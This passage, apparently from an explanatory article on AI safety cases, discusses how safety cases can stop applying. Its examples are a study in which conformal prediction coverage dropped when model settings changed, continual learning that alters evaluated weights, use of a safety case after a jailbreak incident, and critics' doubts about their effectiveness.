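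- **Attackers.** The trigger has to be a measured rise in missed phishing, which requires a steady supply of new labels.

The scope may need more technical detail than a developer expects. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on a multiple-choice benchmark, with a coverage target of 90%. They calibrated the prediction sets under 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads probability over possible answers. Average coverage was 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same settings, but 63.9% when the settings differed, even though the questions and trained models had not changed. A safety case that specified only the model would not have accounted for this drop in coverage.

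Updating a model can keep it from going out of date, but its safety case may no longer apply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a system that keeps learning no longer has the weights its developer evaluated. Developers can delete a harmful document from a search system, but they don't know how to reliably remove something harmful that a model has learned. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues try to keep the safety case valid through updates by making claims about the continuing training process, but those claims are harder to support than claims based on testing fixed weights.

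A safety case can also help after something goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) appearing on social media. The response team could consult the safety case to see whether it already covers such an attack and whether the existing safeguards are enough. Similarly, a team that learned of a new law could check which claims in its safety case relied on the old one.

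Critics say safety cases can create false confidence, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before a company can get a licence to build or operate a plant. But an AI developer that writes its own safety case can also extend it, so an expiry date offers little protection unless someone else can restrict the system when the date passes.
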